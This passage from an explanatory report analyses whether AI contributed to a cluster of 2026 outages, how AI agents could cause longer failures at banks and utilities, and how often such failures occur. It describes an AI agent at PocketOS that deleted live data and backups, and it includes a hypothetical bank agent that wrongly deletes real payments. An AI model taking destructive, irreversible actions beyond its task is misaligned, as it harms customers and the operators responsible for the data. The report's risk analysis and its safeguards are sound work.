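Microsoft's outage is the hardest to classify. The company said early on that it was "not related to cyber or AI", and according to El Cronista its final report ruled out the use of AI tools. That should mean that no AI agent made the damaging change. But the July fix followed the rush in May to repair weaknesses that Mythos had found, and it could have been part of that work. Information Age obtained Microsoft's preliminary report, and its article *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* says only that the update fixed a previous issue.

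Even if the fix repaired a weakness that AI had found, haste would be a poor explanation for the outage. Microsoft released the fix over several weeks, and the defect then went unnoticed for three months. A few more days of testing on the same old machines would not have revealed the defect. The NSA case may also be weaker evidence of haste than it appears, because if staff were installing the October patch, they had nearly four weeks to test it.

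Raj Rajarajan, a security researcher at City St George's, University of London, suggested a different connection, saying that much of today's infrastructure was not designed for the computing demands of large AI services. This may cause failures elsewhere, but it doesn't fit Microsoft's account, in which total traffic had not risen and the extra load on the gateway came from Teams.

### Do seven failures in a week need a common cause?

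The number of failures convinced many people that there must be a connection. T.J. Marlin, who runs Guardrail Technologies, called pure coincidence "statistically improbable" and suspected a shared supplier, update or dependency. The Week's *Are AI-driven outages the new normal?* quoted Senator Josh Hawley as saying that if the failures were unrelated, it would be "the greatest coincidence in the history of the world". Herbert Lin, a cybersecurity scholar at Stanford, thought a common agent very unlikely but would not rule it out.

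How surprising such a cluster is depends on how often large outages happen. Cisco's monitoring service had logged 12 major ones in 2025 by mid-November, according to *Why it feels like your favorite websites keep going down* (Eadicicco, 2025). Twelve outages form 220 possible groups of three. If the outages fall on random days of the year, each group has about a 1 in 2,200 chance of falling within five days, as the Microsoft, FAA and JPMorgan failures did, so a cluster like this would occur in about one year in ten. With 24 outages a year, there are 2,024 groups, and the average rises to almost one cluster a year.

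The higher figure is probably closer to the truth, because Cisco's service monitors the internet and would not normally count a fault inside a bank or an air traffic network. The calculation treats outages as independent, which Marlin doubts, but it shows that three serious failures in five days are not strong evidence against independence.

The seven failures in six days were not equally serious, so they are much easier to explain by chance than seven equally serious ones would be. The list was probably also longer because outages were already getting attention. After the failures at Microsoft and the FAA, a sign-in problem at a hotel chain became national news. A year earlier, three widespread internet outages in less than a month had caused similar alarm, and Eadicicco called their timing a coincidence.

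Some lists also counted the same failure more than once. Cybernews' *Microsoft, banks, flights, and even 911* listed problems with Anthropic's chatbot Claude, although it said these apparently came from the Microsoft outage. Customers of Bank of America and Wells Fargo reported problems on 16 November, but many of them may have been trying to transfer money to or from JPMorgan customers. U.S. Bank and the payment network Zelle said their own systems were working.

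The published causes have no component in common either. Microsoft's defect was in code written for its own gateway, the FAA's trouble began with a device in Arkansas, and JPMorgan's bug was in equipment on its own premises. A link between the JPMorgan and NSA failures remains possible, since PHP is widely used and the bank has said little, but there is no public evidence of one. Aras Nazarovas, a researcher at Cybernews, thought the failures were likely unrelated.

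AI-driven patching could still make outages more common even if no two outages were connected. They would then increase over many months, as different organisations installed different patches, and there would be no particular reason for them to cluster in one week. A rise since early 2026 in the share of outages that begin with a security patch would be better evidence than a cluster. Researchers could measure that share only if operators said what the failed change was for, which Microsoft, JPMorgan and Apple have not done.

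## How could AI cause a larger or longer failure?

The outages with a well-documented AI cause have been small, partly because each agent could reach only one company's data or one minor service. A failure as bad as those at RBS or Rogers would have to spread further or be much harder to repair. This could happen in four main ways, all of which are still mostly predictions. An agent could ruin a company's live data and its backups together. A model that a service depends on could become unavailable. Many institutions could use the same model and make the same mistake. Automated systems could react to one another and turn a small disturbance into a large one.

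### How much do operators let AI do alone?

Most of these dangers grow when AI can act without a person's approval. The best figures come from a survey of British financial firms that the Bank of England and the FCA published in October 2026. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that 80% of respondents already used AI agents and another 14% planned to within a year. But most agents only recommended actions, leaving people to decide and act. Only 2% of respondents had given agents broad autonomy. Even counting planned uses, fewer than 10% expected agents to execute trades, start payments or approve outcomes for customers.

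The 2% probably represents about two firms. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 196 firms took part, but most of the detailed findings come from the 105 that answered the full survey, and the results don't represent the whole sector.

Firms that keep AI out of business decisions can still have a serious accident. Respondents were willing to use agents for coding, and a coding agent can stop payments without being authorized to make them. The agent that deleted PocketOS's database was doing routine work in a test system. AI use is also concentrated in a few firms, with ten respondents running 43% of the reported AI systems and 62% of the most important ones.

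Breeden (2026), the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, wrote in April that financial firms had not yet adopted advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole financial system (*Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). She expected the risks to grow, "potentially rapidly", and said the Bank's Financial Policy Committee had asked for more work on AI agents in payments and markets. The Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system, is also working on sound practices for firms that adopt AI.

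There is less evidence on utilities and telecoms firms. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues describe official adoption at Australian operators as cautious and tightly controlled, but some of their interviewees said that administrators with elevated permissions were among the staff using unapproved chatbots. An administrator can copy a faulty command from a chatbot into a live system, even if the chatbot can't change a router's settings by itself. The researchers also warn about AI features added to products an operator already uses, without a new safety assessment. They did not design the interviews to measure how common each practice is, so there is no figure to compare with the banks' 2%.

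### An agent ruins the data and the backups

This kind of failure starts with an ordinary task, such as clearing out old records, and an agent that has permission to change live data. The agent misjudges which records it can safely change. If its credentials also open the backup store, it can destroy the backups too. At PocketOS, a single command deleted both the live data and the backups because the cloud provider kept them on the same virtual disk.

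Mistakes can also spread to backups that the agent never touches. Many banks run a second data centre that copies every change within seconds, so that it can take over if the first loses power. It copies mistakes just as quickly, and overnight backups then save them too.

Corrupted records can cause a larger and longer failure than deleted ones. If an AI agent leaves balances that are wrong but plausible, the service keeps running and processes new transactions based on them. Deleting the database would stop the service and prompt engineers to look for the cause.

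The failure therefore needs an agent with broad permissions, backups that the agent or its errors can reach, and slow detection. A company can prevent most of the harm by keeping at least one backup under separate credentials, in a form nobody can change for a fixed period. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on advanced AI in critical infrastructure, recommends "bounded deployment", in which the operator gives the AI narrow permissions, isolates it from other systems, keeps a way to roll back its changes and requires a person to approve risky actions.

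An agent that must ask for approval before every action saves little time, and people who receive hundreds of requests stop reading them. A sensible limit on what the agent may do without approval would depend on how many records an action changes and whether engineers can undo it.

### A hypothetical five-day failure at a bank

This case and its numbers are hypothetical. A medium-sized bank handles 3 million transactions a day, spread evenly around the clock. On Monday a crash leaves 400 payments recorded twice. An engineer asks an operations agent to remove the duplicates and keep new ones from building up.

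The agent treats two entries with the same account, amount and date as duplicates, deletes one and adjusts the balance. This removes the 400 duplicates but also some real payments. A landlord whose two tenants each pay £800 appears to have received only one rent, and a passenger's two £3 bus fares become one. The agent wrongly deletes 1% of new transactions, or 1,250 an hour.

| When | What happens | Safeguard that would have ended it here |
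|---|---|---|
| Day 1 (Monday), 2 p.m. | The agent starts changing live records | A trial on a copy of one day's data, which would have shown about 30,000 deletions instead of 400 |
| Day 1, 2:30 p.m. | The agent passes 1,000 deletions, most of them wrong | A limit of 1,000 changes without a person's approval |
| Day 1, midnight | The backup saves the wrong balances, and the bank uses them to decide which overnight payments to make | A rule that stops the overnight run when account totals don't match the payment networks' records |
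| Day 2, 8 a.m. | After 18 hours and 22,500 wrong deletions, complaints lead staff to the fault. They stop the agent, but the second data centre and the latest backup contain the same errors | A copy of the records that runs 24 hours behind |
| Day 2, 10 a.m. | The bank stops outgoing payments and turns to the last clean backup, from the start of Monday. Staff have never rebuilt every account from a backup, and it takes them until the end of Wednesday | A rehearsed restoration |
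| Day 4 (Thursday), 12 a.m. | Engineers start to reprocess every transaction since the clean backup | None, because by now the bank can only work through the backlog |
| Day 5 (Friday), noon | Balances are up to date and payments restart. Staff still have to correct charges and payments that the bank wrongly refused | None |

On Thursday, the bank starts processing a backlog of three days of transactions, or 9 million. It can process 9 million a day, but 3 million new ones arrive daily, so the backlog shrinks by 6 million a day and takes a day and a half to clear. If the bank had rehearsed the restoration, engineers might have started at noon on Tuesday, with a backlog of 4.5 million, and finished by 6 a.m. on Wednesday.

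The delayed copy would have been better still. At 8 a.m. on Tuesday it would have held the correct records from 8 a.m. on Monday, leaving 3 million transactions to process by 8 p.m. A copy running only six hours behind would have been useless, because the errors were already 18 hours old. Companies therefore have to base the delay on how long a fault could go unnoticed.

This recovery also depends on a separate record of the original payments, which the agent couldn't change. Without one, the bank would have to piece together its customers' transactions from other banks and payment networks, which would probably take longer than five days.

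The least plausible part of the story is Monday night. Banks have long compared totals as a routine check, so the check would have to fail, or its warning would have to go unread until morning. For the failure to last until Friday, a bank would have to miss several such chances to catch the problem in a row. But the safeguards together may offer less protection than they appear to, since a bank careless enough to give the agent unlimited access may also have neglected its restoration drills.

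### A model becomes unavailable

The invented bank could switch off its agent at once because nothing else depended on it. Switching off a model that makes decisions all day is harder. Suppose a bank's payment system flags 20,000 payments a day as possible fraud. A model clears 19,000 of them, and 40 employees check the other 1,000. If the model goes offline, the employees can still check only 1,000 a day, so after five days 95,000 payments are waiting.

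The model could go offline because the provider's computers fail, the provider retires it, or a government restricts access. An outage usually ends without the bank doing anything, but a retirement or restriction may be permanent. If it is, the bank has to test a replacement, which may treat the same payments differently even with the same instructions.

One withdrawal of AI models has already affected financial institutions. The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB) monitors threats to the EU's financial system as a whole. Its July 2026 paper, *Addressing frontier AI models with cyber capabilities from a financial stability perspective*, reports that Anthropic suspended all customers' access to certain models, citing US export controls. Selected banks, technology companies and governments had been using the models to find weaknesses in important software. The suspension could slow that work,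 but it didn't stop payments, because the models weren't handling any. The case shows that access can end for political reasons even when the provider's computers are working. This matters especially in Europe, since all but one of the leading AI providers that its financial sector uses are based outside the EU.

Dependence on outside suppliers is growing in Britain too. According to Lewis Silkin's summary of the October survey, third-party products made up 39% of the AI systems that firms reported and 53% of the most important ones. The three largest cloud and computing providers accounted for 79% of reported relationships with suppliers of that kind, and the three largest providers of direct access to models accounted for 54% in their category. Many firms said their cloud suppliers were critical and hard to replace, but only a minority had tested a plan for leaving one.

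The obvious protection is a second AI provider, though this helps little if both providers rent computers from the same cloud company. In November 2026 the Bank of England advised financial firms not to rely on one supplier for critical software in general, citing recent outages in Microsoft's and Google's cloud services, according to Milliken and Seers in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges*.

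A simpler fallback may be more dependable. The bank with 20,000 suspicious payments could release small ones automatically and have staff review only the large ones, accepting some fraud for a few days. Duffus and May (2026), in *Who Is Authorized to Shut Off the Bank's AI?*, argue that a shut-off switch is useless if managers are afraid to use it because the business would stop. They want each bank to name the person who can stop a model, test what happens when it stops, and make sure its contracts let it act when a supplier runs the system. Their employer, Wolters Kluwer, asked 230 US banking professionals where they felt least prepared, and about 72% named either shut-off procedures or reporting AI failures to regulators. Wolters Kluwer sells compliance services, so it benefits from such worries, but the advice is sound and would cost little compared with a week-long backlog.

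### Many institutions make the same mistake

A faulty model that keeps running can do wider damage than one that stops, especially if several companies use it. Suppose five banks each handle 10% of a country's payments and use the same fraud-checking model, and an update makes the model reject a fifth of legitimate payments. If only one bank installed the update, 2% of the country's payments would fail, and many customers could use another bank. If all five installed it, this common-mode failure would block 10% of payments, and a second account at another of the five banks would not help.

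Such an error can also build up slowly. In April 2025 the Bank of England's *Financial Stability in Focus* warned that common weaknesses in widely used models could cause many firms to misjudge the same risks. For example, if a model underestimates how many borrowers will default, every bank using it lends too much to the same kind of customer. Managers who compare their bank with competitors see nothing unusual, because the competitors have made the same mistake. When the borrowers default, the banks all lose money at the same time. That would be more a financial crisis than an outage, and fixing the software would not recover the money.

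Thapa and colleagues are mainly concerned with attackers, who could tamper with one model or its supporting software and so reach every operator that uses it. A mistake in an update would spread the same way.

Two banks that use the same supplier won't necessarily make the same error, because they can use different versions of a model, give it different instructions and combine it with their own data. Market share figures therefore show how many firms could be exposed, not how many would fail together. The risk of failing together is greatest when firms receive the same update at the same time and act on the results automatically. Firms can reduce this risk by installing updates in different weeks and keeping the previous version so they can switch back. If the model suddenly rejects three times as many payments as usual, a bank could also stop using its decisions until a person has checked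 them.

AI can also lead many institutions to make the same mistake even if none of them uses it. *Warning of the European Systemic Risk Board* (2026) explains that banks may test patches less thoroughly if AI finds many serious weaknesses in a short time. If they all install the same badly tested patch within a few days, they could fail at the same time.

AI could make patching deadlines impossible to meet. Software makers often have about 90 days to prepare a patch before anyone publishes the weakness. But once the patch is released, current models can turn it into a working attack in well under a day, according to the ESRB. A bank that needs three days to test and install the patch would be exposed for at least two. Temporarily isolating the vulnerable system would be safer than skipping the tests, if the bank can run without it.

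The European Systemic Risk Board raised its rating of cyber risk to the whole financial system from "elevated" in March 2026 to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). UK Finance (2026), the British banks' trade association, reports that the Bank of England's July assessment linked shorter deadlines for patching weaknesses to a higher risk of disruption.

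### Automated systems react to one another

Besides failing at the same time, as in these examples, institutions can make one another's failures worse. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports a warning from the Bank of England, whose Financial Policy Committee assessed the risk in November 2026. The Bank said that AI agents that respond to similar information or deal with one another across firms could amplify price swings and shortages of ready money.

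In a market, the process could start with bad news that lowers a share price by 1%. Suppose that for every 1% fall, the agents sell enough to lower the price by another 0.5%. The falls are then 1%, 0.5%, 0.25% and so on, which add up to about 2%. If the agents' selling lowers the price by 0.9% for every 1% fall, the total is about 10%. If it lowers the price by 1% or more for every 1% fall, the selling continues until something else stops it.

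Ordinary trading programs can also behave like this. AI would make the problem worse if many agents used similar models and reacted the same way to the same news, but would reduce it if their reactions varied more than those of today's programs. Nobody knows yet which is more likely. Breeden says the Bank is working with foreign counterparts on simulations to find out when trading agents act alike, and whether designers could give them goals that take account of the public interest. Exchanges can already interrupt the loop by pausing trading after a sharp fall.

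Agents that manage ordinary people's money could cause a similar problem for a bank. If a bank's app failed briefly and thousands of customers' agents moved their savings elsewhere within minutes, the bank could run short of cash. This could happen only if customers let their agents move money without asking them, and a daily limit on such transfers would slow the withdrawals.

Power networks have less time, because supply and demand must match from moment to moment. Automatic controllers correct any difference. If the network is short of 100 megawatts and three controllers each add 100, unaware of the others, the shortage becomes a surplus of 200. Each controller then cuts 200, which leaves a shortage of 400, and the swings keep doubling. Grid engineers avoid this by having each controller make only part of the correction. That is harder to arrange with AI systems whose responses nobody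 can fully predict, particularly if the systems belong to different companies.

Thapa and colleagues warn that protective systems can amplify a disturbance in this way. They also describe a cascading failure in which a bad demand forecast leads operators to run the wrong power stations. Safety devices then disconnect overloaded lines, and the load moves to other lines. AWS's automatic safeguards, which did not use AI, worsened its October 2025 outage in a similar way.

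The ESRB notes that waiting for a person to respond to a cyberattack gives the intruder more time, but an automatic response can itself interrupt services. An AI system that disconnects every suspicious machine could shut down more of a bank's operations than the attacker would have.

Of the four mechanisms, the spread of failures between systems has the least support. Thapa and colleagues reviewed 226 sources, of which only 23 dealt with it, compared with 157 on new capabilities for attackers and defenders. They call the evidence sparse, partly because such cascades are hard to observe. For now, the argument rests mainly on how coupled systems behave in general, which is a good reason to test for the problem but gives little indication of its size.

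People are too slow to approve every action an AI takes in a power network. Sharma and Pursiainen would let AI balance loads within milliseconds without approval, as long as it stays inside fixed safety limits and has a fallback. They would require a person's approval before the AI restores service after a failure, because a mistake could do serious damage and there is usually time to ask. In a large crisis, they would have people set the goals and limits for the AI's actions.

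### Can AI make outages shorter?

AI may also prevent outages or end them sooner. It can spot unusual readings, summarise thousands of alerts, search old incident reports and suggest a repair. It can find defects before they cause trouble, as it did in Microsoft's software in 2026. A fair estimate of AI's effect on reliability would subtract the outages it prevents from those it causes.

The time AI could save depends on how long engineers spend looking for the cause of an outage. In the Rogers outage, they spent about 14 of the 26 hours finding the cause, so an AI tool that found it in one hour would have cut the outage to about 13 hours. Even instant diagnosis would have made little difference in the CrowdStrike outage, because most of the delay came from repairing computers by hand.

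The tool would also have to work during the outage. An AI tool that relied on Rogers's network would have lost its connection, as the company's own engineers did.

Direct measurements of whether AI shortens outages are hard to find. According to Thapa and colleagues, researchers mostly measure how accurately or quickly a system detects a problem, often on recorded data. Operators care about how long the problem takes to contain. Suppose a new detector notices faults in one minute instead of 20 but raises 30 false alarms a day. If each takes ten minutes to check, staff lose five hours a day, and a real alarm may have to wait. The detector would do well in a published test but could still make outages longer.

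Researchers have better measurements of what AI can do for attackers. The UK's AI Security Institute built a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which it estimates would take a person 20 hours. The ESRB reports that models from late 2025 completed 34% of it on average, and that the newest models in its July 2026 note could complete all of it. Defenders can use the same ability to find weaknesses in their own networks, but they still have to repair those weaknesses without breaking something. The ESRB expects defenders to benefit more than attackers in the long run, but it expects the benefits to arrive gradually over the next few years, with attackers ahead in the meantime.

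Sharma and Pursiainen argue that AI is more useful for preparing for a crisis and learning from it than for making decisions during one, because a new kind of failure may not resemble anything in the AI's training data. People also do badly under stress, so the best arrangement may be for AI to suggest causes and engineers to check them.

An AI tool needs different permissions for different jobs. It only has to read logs and settings to diagnose a fault. To restore a database, it must be able to overwrite one, and an agent with that permission can also destroy good records. In an outage like Rogers's, an operator could get most of the benefit from a tool that can't change anything.

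## How likely are such failures?

Short bank outages are common, and outages that last for days are rare. Nobody has a reliable figure for how often AI causes either kind, because the worst failures are too few to measure and companies often don't disclose the cause. Anyone estimating the frequency therefore has to start with how often services fail for any reason, and then consider what AI changes.

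### How often do services fail?

The best public figures on bank outages come from nine British banks and building societies, which reported 158 outages to Parliament's Treasury Committee for January 2023 to February 2025. The outages caused 803 hours of disruption in total. On average, each firm had about eight outages a year, lasting about five hours each.

Individual banks differ widely from the averages. According to Computer Weekly's *Big bank systems crashed for over 800 hours in last two years*, Barclays reported 33 incidents and Bank of Ireland four. NatWest's 13 incidents lasted about 15 hours on average, compared with five and a half hours for HSBC's 32.

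Some of the variation comes from how the banks counted. GRIP's *Major UK banks had 803 hours of outages* warns that the banks classified and described incidents too differently for close comparison. Barclays, for example, included 18 incidents that affected payment processing but not its app, branches or cards, and it gave no hours for them. Its other 15 incidents lasted 93 hours in total, so its average outage was 2.8 hours if the 18 are included and 6.2 hours if they are not.

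Other counts are hard to reconcile with the committee's. Flanagan's *What to do if your banking app goes down* reports 22 outages at Lloyds Bank and 20 each at Halifax and Bank of Scotland in the year to March 2026. All three belong to Lloyds Banking Group, which reported only 12 incidents in 26 months to the committee. The group may have become less reliable, but the newer count may also include smaller faults, and one fault could appear under all three brands.

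Surveys of data centres are more encouraging. Uptime Institute's *Annual outage analysis 2026* (2026) finds that the number of outages per site has fallen for five years in a row, though the decline has slowed recently. About one operator in ten said its latest outage was serious or severe, and one in five said its latest impactful outage cost more than $1 million. In another Uptime Institute survey (2026), fewer than half of operators reported any outage in the past three years. If both results hold for the same operators, fewer than one in 20 had an outage in those three years and rated the latest one serious or severe.

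These surveys rely on operators to report their own failures and judge how serious they were. Uptime Institute's *Uptime Announces Annual Outage Analysis Report 2026* (2026) says the analysis also uses information from members and public reports, which are more likely to cover outages that people noticed. An outage rate per site also doesn't account for the size of the site. Suppose companies move their work from three data centres into one that fails half as often. Each customer then sees half as many outages, but each outage affects three times as many people.

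Power outages are so common that a small effect of AI would be very hard to see. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Analysis shows power outages cost US electricity customers billions* counts 6,533 major outages in the United States in 2024, or about 18 a day. An outage is major if it affects 30,000 customers or 15% of a county's customers, whichever is less. The laboratory counted 4,666 in 2018, so the total grew by 40% in six years (the laboratory says 29%, which doesn't match its counts). Fifty extra outages caused by AI in 2024 would have raised that year's total by less than 1%.

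### Why are multi-day failures harder to estimate?

An average of five hours is weak evidence about the chance of a failure that lasts for days. The committee's totals omit the most useful case, the Barclays outage that began on 31 January 2025. They also omit outages at various banks on 28 February, according to the committee's notice, which is reproduced in a forum thread, *Treasury committee demanding answers on IT outages*. HSBC reported a 38-hour fault after the CrowdStrike update, but GRIP says that it affected only 40 customers. Including the Barclays outage, the nine firms had one known outage in 26 months that disrupted large numbers of customers for more than a day.

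A Poisson model can turn this count into a probability. It assumes that events happen independently and at a steady average rate. One event in 26 months, or 2.17 years, is a rate of 0.46 a year. The chance of at least one event in a year is 1 − e^(−0.46), which is about 37%.

One event in 26 months is compatible with very different underlying rates. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.012 to 2.57 events a year, which means the chance of at least one event in a given year could be anywhere from about 1% to 92%. At the lower rate, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing one or more events in 26 months. At the higher rate, there would be a 2.5% chance of seeing no more than one.

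The result also depends on what counts as a multi-day failure. Barclays' worst disruption lasted only about a day. If only failures like those at RBS or TSB count, there were none in the period, and the 95% range would run from zero to about 82%.

Large British banks had at least three long outages in the 14 years from 2012 to 2025, at RBS in 2012, TSB in 2018 and Barclays in 2025. That suggests about a 19% chance of at least one such outage each year, with a range of 4% to 47%, or roughly 2% per bank per year across about ten large banks. The true rate could be higher, because these are only the best-known cases. Banks have also replaced much of their technology since 2012, so the older cases are a weaker guide to the present.

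The assumption of independence is doubtful too, because banks that share a cloud provider can fail together. Sharing a provider might not raise the average number of bank failures per year, but more years would have none and a few would have several at once.

### A few outages cause much of the loss

A single large outage can lead to as much compensation as many other incidents combined. Barclays estimated that it had paid customers less than £5 million for its 33 incidents. BBC's *Banks to pay customers millions after month's worth of IT outages* gives figures for seven of the other eight firms, which add up to about £1.2 million. Compensation for almost all of the 158 incidents therefore came to less than £6.2 million. Barclays expected to pay about that much for the January 2025 outage alone. TSB paid over five times that total after its 2018 failure, and RBS paid over eleven times after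 its 2012 failure.

Statisticians call losses like these heavy-tailed, meaning that very large losses are rare but still make up much of the total. Suppose outages ten times as costly are ten times as rare. In a decade, a country's banks might have 1,000 outages costing £10,000 each, 100 costing £100,000, ten costing £1 million and one costing £10 million. Each group totals £10 million, so the largest outage alone causes a quarter of all losses.

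A researcher who studied one typical year would probably miss that outage and put the average yearly loss at £3 million. Ten years of records would raise the estimate to £4 million. A century of records would probably also include a £100 million outage, raising it to £5 million. The estimate rises with longer records even though the banks have not become less reliable.

A few years without a very costly AI failure are weak evidence that such failures are impossible or unimportant. They are also no evidence that one is coming, because such a record is consistent with both a small risk and no risk.

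### What would AI change?

Many outages begin when someone changes a working system. The harm from such outages depends on four things:

**hours lost per customer = number of changes × chance that a change causes an outage × share of customers hit × hours to recover**

Suppose a bank makes 8,000 changes a year and one in 1,000 causes an outage, for a total of eight outages. If each affects 10% of customers for five hours, the average customer loses four hours of service a year. If AI doubles the number of changes and nothing else changes, the average loss rises to eight hours. Releasing each change in stages could halve the share of customers affected and bring the loss back to four hours. But if engineers also needed twice as long to repair code that none of them had written, the loss would return to eight hours.

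AI could improve or worsen most of these factors. AI tools can make failures less likely by testing code more thoroughly, but they can also lead people to approve code without reading it. They can find the cause of an outage sooner, but an agent that damages the backups makes recovery much slower.

The formula works well for ordinary outages but understates the worst ones, because faults that hit everyone are often slow to repair. Suppose one outage hits 10% of customers for an hour and another hits all of them for ten hours. The average customer loses 10.1 hours, but the formula gives only about six hours, because it multiplies the two outages by the average share of customers affected (55%) and the average duration (5.5 hours).

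### Does AI-written code fail more often?

Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, a proposal that colleagues can review before it is merged into the program. If the change turns out to be bad, they can revert, or undo, it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year.

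The company roughly reached the goal in the tenth month. To estimate how much of the increase came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose AI use had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept rising with experience. With the strictest controls, it reached 1.5 times the earlier level. Developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools, so the size of AI's effect is uncertain.

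The share of changes that developers reverted stayed flat, and so did the rate of fixes after release into the main code. But if the share of bad changes stays the same while the total number of changes doubles, the number of bad changes also doubles.

The number of outages would probably rise by less than that. Barclays attributed 12 of its 33 incidents to technology changes, 10 to operational error and 7 to suppliers. If its own changes doubled and everything else stayed the same, it would have 45 incidents, or 36% more. If its suppliers' failures also doubled because they too used AI to write more software, it would have 52, or 58% more. This assumes the extra changes are as risky as the old ones, which nobody has shown for a bank.

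The effect may be smaller in a bank's core systems. He and colleagues found that output increased most in newer code and barely at all in old code, and banks run many essential services on old systems. They also consider their company unusually favourable for AI adoption, with no limit on how much developers could use the tools, so a typical bank might see fewer extra changes. However, AI tools can also find security weaknesses in old software, so those systems may still need more patches.

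Revert rates are a poor measure of severe outages. A revert counts once whether it removes a button in the wrong colour or a fault that stops every payment. Engineers also often repair a bad change with another change instead of reverting it. Some defects appear too late for a study of this length to catch. The fix that brought down Microsoft's email had run for more than three months before it failed. An agent that deletes a database with a direct command, as happened at PocketOS, submits no pull request that could be reverted.

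### Are people still checking the code?

The clearest downside at the company was in human review. Each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests as before, automated tools soon reviewed more of them than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. Flat revert rates suggest that this had done no visible harm by April 2026. But engineers also learn how their colleagues' code works by reviewing it, which they need to know when something breaks at night.

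Public software projects show a similar decline. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers projects from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI use, and this share held steady from early 2024. The share was typically about eight percentage points lower for pull requests with signs of AI use.

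The number of comments fell much further. By June 2026, reviewers made 64% fewer comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes than they had made on changes in early 2024, and 54% fewer on changes with no trace of AI. Attention to the latter fell too, perhaps because reviewers had more to read overall or because some developers used AI without leaving a trace. Fewer comments could also mean that the code had improved, but that is unlikely to fully explain such a large decline.

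*On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source software, finds that most pull requests written jointly by a human and an AI tool were closed without explicit review. About two-thirds of these came from contributors who did not own the code they were changing. Projects approved contributions from people with little ownership faster and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for human-only work.

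Banks and power companies have stricter rules than most open-source projects, so these figures do not measure code review at critical infrastructure companies. But these companies often run open-source code, and a defect that a volunteer reviewer misses can end up in their systems.

Research on code quality is mixed. He et al. cite one study in which developers rewrote agent-written code more often than other code, and a controlled experiment that found AI-assisted code no harder to maintain. The most defensible conclusion is that AI increases the number of changes, but its effect on the chance that a given change causes an outage is still unknown.

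### Why not simply count AI incidents?

Counting past AI failures would be a direct way to estimate their likelihood, but incident databases such as the OECD's record only failures that become public. If 200 AI-related outages happened every year, and journalists reported 10% of them in the first year and 20% in the second, the number of recorded cases would rise from 20 to 40 a year while the real number stayed the same. A database can also miss a real increase if companies become more secretive.

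Uncertainty about causes also makes estimates less accurate. Amazon's six-hour shop outage in March 2026 would dominate any count of losses from AI failures, but the company's documents link AI only to a much smaller outage three days earlier. Including the larger outage multiplies the number of lost orders by more than 50. A careful database would list both outages and record how strong the evidence is that AI was involved in each.

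Even a complete count of failures would not give a failure rate, because nobody knows how many tasks AI agents perform. Ten deleted databases would be alarming if agents had performed a thousand tasks, but would suggest they were very reliable if they had performed a billion.

The absence of a confirmed AI-caused outage at a bank or utility is only partly reassuring. Suppose 1,000 such organisations used AI agents for a year and none reported a serious outage caused by an agent. If all such outages were reported, the underlying rate could still be as high as three a year across the group, at 95% confidence. If only half were reported, it could be as high as six.

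### What do forecasters expect?

Several public forecasts cover costly AI failures, but their definitions differ from that of a mid-severity failure. On Metaculus, a site where people give probabilities for precisely worded questions, *Before 2032, will we see an event precipitated by AI malfunction* requires "at least 100 deaths and/or at least $1B" in economic damage, measured in 2021 dollars. Another version of the question requires at least 1,000 deaths or $200 billion.

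The LessWrong post *Probability of AI caused disaster* explains that both questions require an AI system to behave unexpectedly. A disaster that a person ordered an AI to cause would not count. By the same logic, a disaster caused by a rushed patch for a weakness that AI had found would not count either.

Manifold users bet play money on such questions. The market *Will AI cause an incident resulting in $1b of losses* counts each death as $10 million of damage and requires that the incident would not have happened without the AI. Two smaller markets cover only 2026. One, *Will there be an AI loss of control incident*, requires more than $100 million in damage from an AI that acts in ways its developers did not intend, escapes human oversight or causes harm by itself. The other is on whether a company worth more than $10 billion will suffer serious damage from an AI agent that its own staff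 started for a harmless purpose.

| Site | Event | Deadline | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | AI malfunction causes 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | Before 2032 | 80% |
| Metaculus | AI malfunction causes 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in damage | Before 2032 | 40% |
| Metaculus | A cyberattack on AI systems causes a significant US blackout | Before 2028 | 11% |
| Manifold | AI causes $1 billion in damage, counting deaths | End of 2026 | 25% |
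| Manifold | The same | End of 2030 | 71% |
| Manifold | Loss of control causes over $100 million in damage | During 2026 | 25% |
| Manifold | A large company's own agent does it serious damage | During 2026 | 21% |

The three Metaculus figures date from October 2025. An 80% chance over a little more than six years works out to about 23% a year if the risk stays constant. That is high, but a billion dollars is not an extreme threshold for an outage. One consultancy put the losses from Microsoft's email failure in November 2026 at $7 billion, and a similar failure would qualify if an AI malfunction caused it. A plane crash or a huge trading loss would also qualify, so only part of the 80% concerns outages.

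The forecasts for larger events deserve less trust. Damage of $200 billion is 200 times the lower threshold, yet forecasters considered that question half as likely to come true. The question could also come true through 1,000 deaths, only ten times the lower threshold, which may partly explain the forecast. There were also few forecasters, and the probability rose from 25% to 40% as their number grew from 36 to 41. Manifold's market on large companies had only seven traders.

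### Forecasts from consultancies and insurers

Gartner (2026), a business and technology consultancy, made the most specific prediction about infrastructure, saying on 12 February 2026 that by 2028 "misconfigured AI" would "shut down national critical infrastructure in a G20 country". The prediction applies to cyber-physical systems, in which computers control physical equipment such as pumps or power lines. As worded, it includes no probability and no minimum size or duration, so an hour without power in one city and a week without power across a country might both count. People could also dispute whether to blame the "misconfigured" AI or the person who set it up, as they did after the Kiro outage.

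Gartner sells advice to companies that manage these technologies, so it benefits when those companies worry about them. It recommends giving people a way to override the AI safely, which is sensible whether or not its prediction comes true.

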